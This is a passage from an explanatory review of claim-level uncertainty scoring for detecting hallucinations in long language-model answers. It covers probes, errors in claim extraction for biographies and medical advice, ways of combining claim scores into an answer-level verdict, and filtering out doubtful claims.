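Probes trained on long texts also worked on short answers, but probes trained on short answers did not perform as well on long texts. So for probes too, good results on trivia questions are a poor guide to performance on long outputs. Probes trained on one model also detected invented entities in text by other models, which suggests that they pick up more than the uncertainty of the model that wrote the text. In principle, probes could learn to recognise an error that a model repeats in every sample, which comparing samples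 cannot reveal.

### Errors made while extracting claims

A claim-level score applies to the extracted claim, which may not match what the text stated. In an example from *SeSE*, DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote that Danny Faure, a former president of Seychelles, had earlier been minister of finance. The printed list of extracted claims instead has him as minister of the environment, labels that claim false and gives finance as the correction, so it counts an error against a correct statement.

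Such distortions seem to be rare in plain factual prose. Bouchard and colleagues checked 410 claims from 15 answers by hand. One misstated the answer, 13 were correct but needed surrounding text to make sense, and the lists had left out three claims. Two of the researchers did the checking themselves, and 15 answers is a small sample, but an error rate of a few per cent would hardly affect the comparisons above.

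Biographies and encyclopedic facts are easy to split into claims because most of their sentences make unconditional statements about a named subject. Medical advice is harder to split. *MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2025) studies answers to patients' questions, including 300 from a Reddit forum where verified doctors reply. A language model had expanded the doctors' answers with explanations and expressions of sympathy. When GPT-4o-mini split such answers using the standard FActScore prompt, which was written for biographies, many of the resulting claims were unusable. The table lists the paper's seven kinds of error and the likely effect of each on a score.

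| Error | Example or description | Likely effect on a score |
|---|---|---|
| Claim that nobody can check | "I spoke to your doctor" | Gets a score although no source could settle it |
| Invented content | "The tests are rare", from a sentence that said *if* they are rare | Counts against the answer although the answer never said it |
| Lost condition | Advice to see a specialist, without the condition that came first | May lose the support of samples that state the condition |
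| Wrong form | An instruction such as "Take ibuprofen for your pain" | Gives an entailment judge nothing that is true or false |
| Missing context | "Ice is good for this situation" | Can gain support from a sample about another situation |
| Repetition | The same fact in two or more claims | Gives one fact extra weight in an average |
| Omission | Content that no claim covers | Leaves an error without any score |

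One sentence can produce several of these errors at once. In the original sentence, the doctors might recommend a specialist who knew the tests better if the tests were rare or uncommon. The program split this into three claims: the tests are rare, the tests are uncommon, and they may recommend a specialist. The first two claims present part of the condition as fact. The third omits the condition and leaves it unclear who "they" are.

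Huang and colleagues wrote a new prompt with instructions against each kind of error and eight worked medical examples. It extracted up to three times as many valid claims as existing methods. Much of this gain came from content that VeriScore, a stricter extractor, left out. VeriScore avoids most badly formed claims, but it extracts far fewer claims overall, so some of an answer's content goes unscored. Huang and colleagues also found that an answer's measured accuracy changed significantly with the extraction method, the reference texts and the language model used for checking. Two studies of the same answers may therefore report different accuracy only because they split and checked the answers differently.

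The size of the extracted claims also matters. Large claims, like whole sentences, can mix true and false statements. Very small claims make questions ambiguous, as with Katherine Ryan's professions, and can cause one fact to be counted several times. The prompt that Bouchard and colleagues used includes a model answer about the astronaut Michael Collins. It lists as separate claims that he was the Command Module Pilot, that he was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11, and that he was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11 in 1969. If a text named the wrong mission, two of these claims would be false, but a wrong year would make only one false.

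Listing the same claim more than once can considerably distort the accuracy score for a whole answer. Suppose an answer makes ten claims and one is false, so it is 90% accurate. If the extractor lists the false claim three times, three of the twelve listed claims are false and the measured accuracy is 75%.

Subjective claims should not be scored. Bouchard and colleagues had a language model sort the claims into objective and subjective ones, and tested only the objective ones. A working system would need the same filter, or it would score remarks such as "the question is cute", another claim that *MedScore* found.

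### From claim scores to a verdict on the answer

A system that must show or withhold a whole answer needs to combine the claim scores into one number. This is usually the mean, but an answer that should be shown can have the same mean as one that should be withheld.

Take two answers with ten claims each and ten samples to check them. In answer A, all ten samples support nine of the claims, and none supports the tenth. In answer B, nine of the ten samples support every claim.

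| Way of combining | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0.9 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 0.9 |
| Mean after removing claims at or below 0.5 | 1.0 (nine claims left) | 0.9 (ten claims left) |

The minimum reveals the one low-scoring claim in answer A, but the mean does not. If the scores were exact probabilities, both answers would contain one false claim on average. But answer A would be certain to contain one, while answer B would have a 35% chance of containing none. The mean is useful for estimating what share of a text is right, and the minimum is better when a single error makes the text unusable, as it would for a patient reading a dosage.

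Taking the minimum becomes less reliable as answers get longer. Suppose each true claim has a 5% chance of low support because the samples happen not to mention it, independently of the others. An answer with ten true claims then has a 40% chance of containing at least one such claim, and an answer with 50 has a 92% chance. A cut-off on the minimum would flag nearly every long answer, including accurate ones. The same compounding keeps two long answers from matching in a cluster, so taking the minimum brings back much of the problem that splitting the answer into claims had solved.

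Bouchard and colleagues compared several ways of combining claim scores into one score per answer. Using the minimum instead of the mean lowered the correlation with an answer's accuracy by 0.10 to 0.17 on average. The geometric mean and a weighted average beat the plain mean in about a fifth of cases, but the mean did best overall. The test favours the mean, because it defined an answer's accuracy as the average of its claim labels. A test of which method best detects answers with at least one serious error would need labels for whether each answer contains one. Bouchard and colleagues note that the minimum may be preferable when missing an unsupported claim has serious consequences.

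### Removing the doubtful claims

A program can also use the scores to edit the answer. It drops every claim that scores below a cut-off and has a language model write a new text from the rest. Jiang and colleagues proposed this method, which they call uncertainty-aware decoding, and Bouchard and colleagues tested it on all five models. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on biographies, dropping the lower-scoring half of the claims raised the share of correct claims from 72% to about 90%. Accuracy improved for every model on both test sets, most with claim-response scoring and least with question-based scoring.

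The filter raises accuracy but also removes many correct claims. Of 1,000 claims, about 723 were right and 277 wrong before filtering. If 90% of the remaining 500 are right, the filter kept 450 right claims and 50 wrong ones. It therefore removed 227 of the wrong claims (82%) and 273 of the right ones (38%), so more than half of the claims it removed were right.

When samples that omit a claim count against it, the filter tends to keep the facts that the model mentions in most samples, which are usually the best known, and to delete other true claims. For the model that knows fifteen facts and mentions any five of them, each true claim has the support of a third of the samples on average. With ten samples, the chance that more than half support a given claim is about 8%, so a cut-off of 0.5 would delete around 92% of a text that contained no errors. Counting only contradictions would delete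 none of it, but would let more invented details through.

Graph scoring can replace some of the lost content because it scores the claims in every sample. A program can then add to the new text well-supported claims that the original answer left out. In the experiments by Bouchard and colleagues, the samples contained about three times as many distinct claims as the original answer. Recovering this content is probably the best reason to use the graph, since it improves the ranking of claims only a little.

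The edited text can also mislead readers. The accuracy figures describe the claims that the program kept, and the language model that joins them into prose may add connections that none of them states. A kept claim may also depend on a deleted one. For example, the text may still mention a man's architecture award after the program has removed the claim that he was an architect. The edited text also reads as more certain than the original, because it doesn't show that doubtful claims were removed. Bouchard and colleagues warn that readers may rely too heavily on it, although some errors remain. Their software therefore also returns the original answer, with the score of every claim and a list of those it removed.
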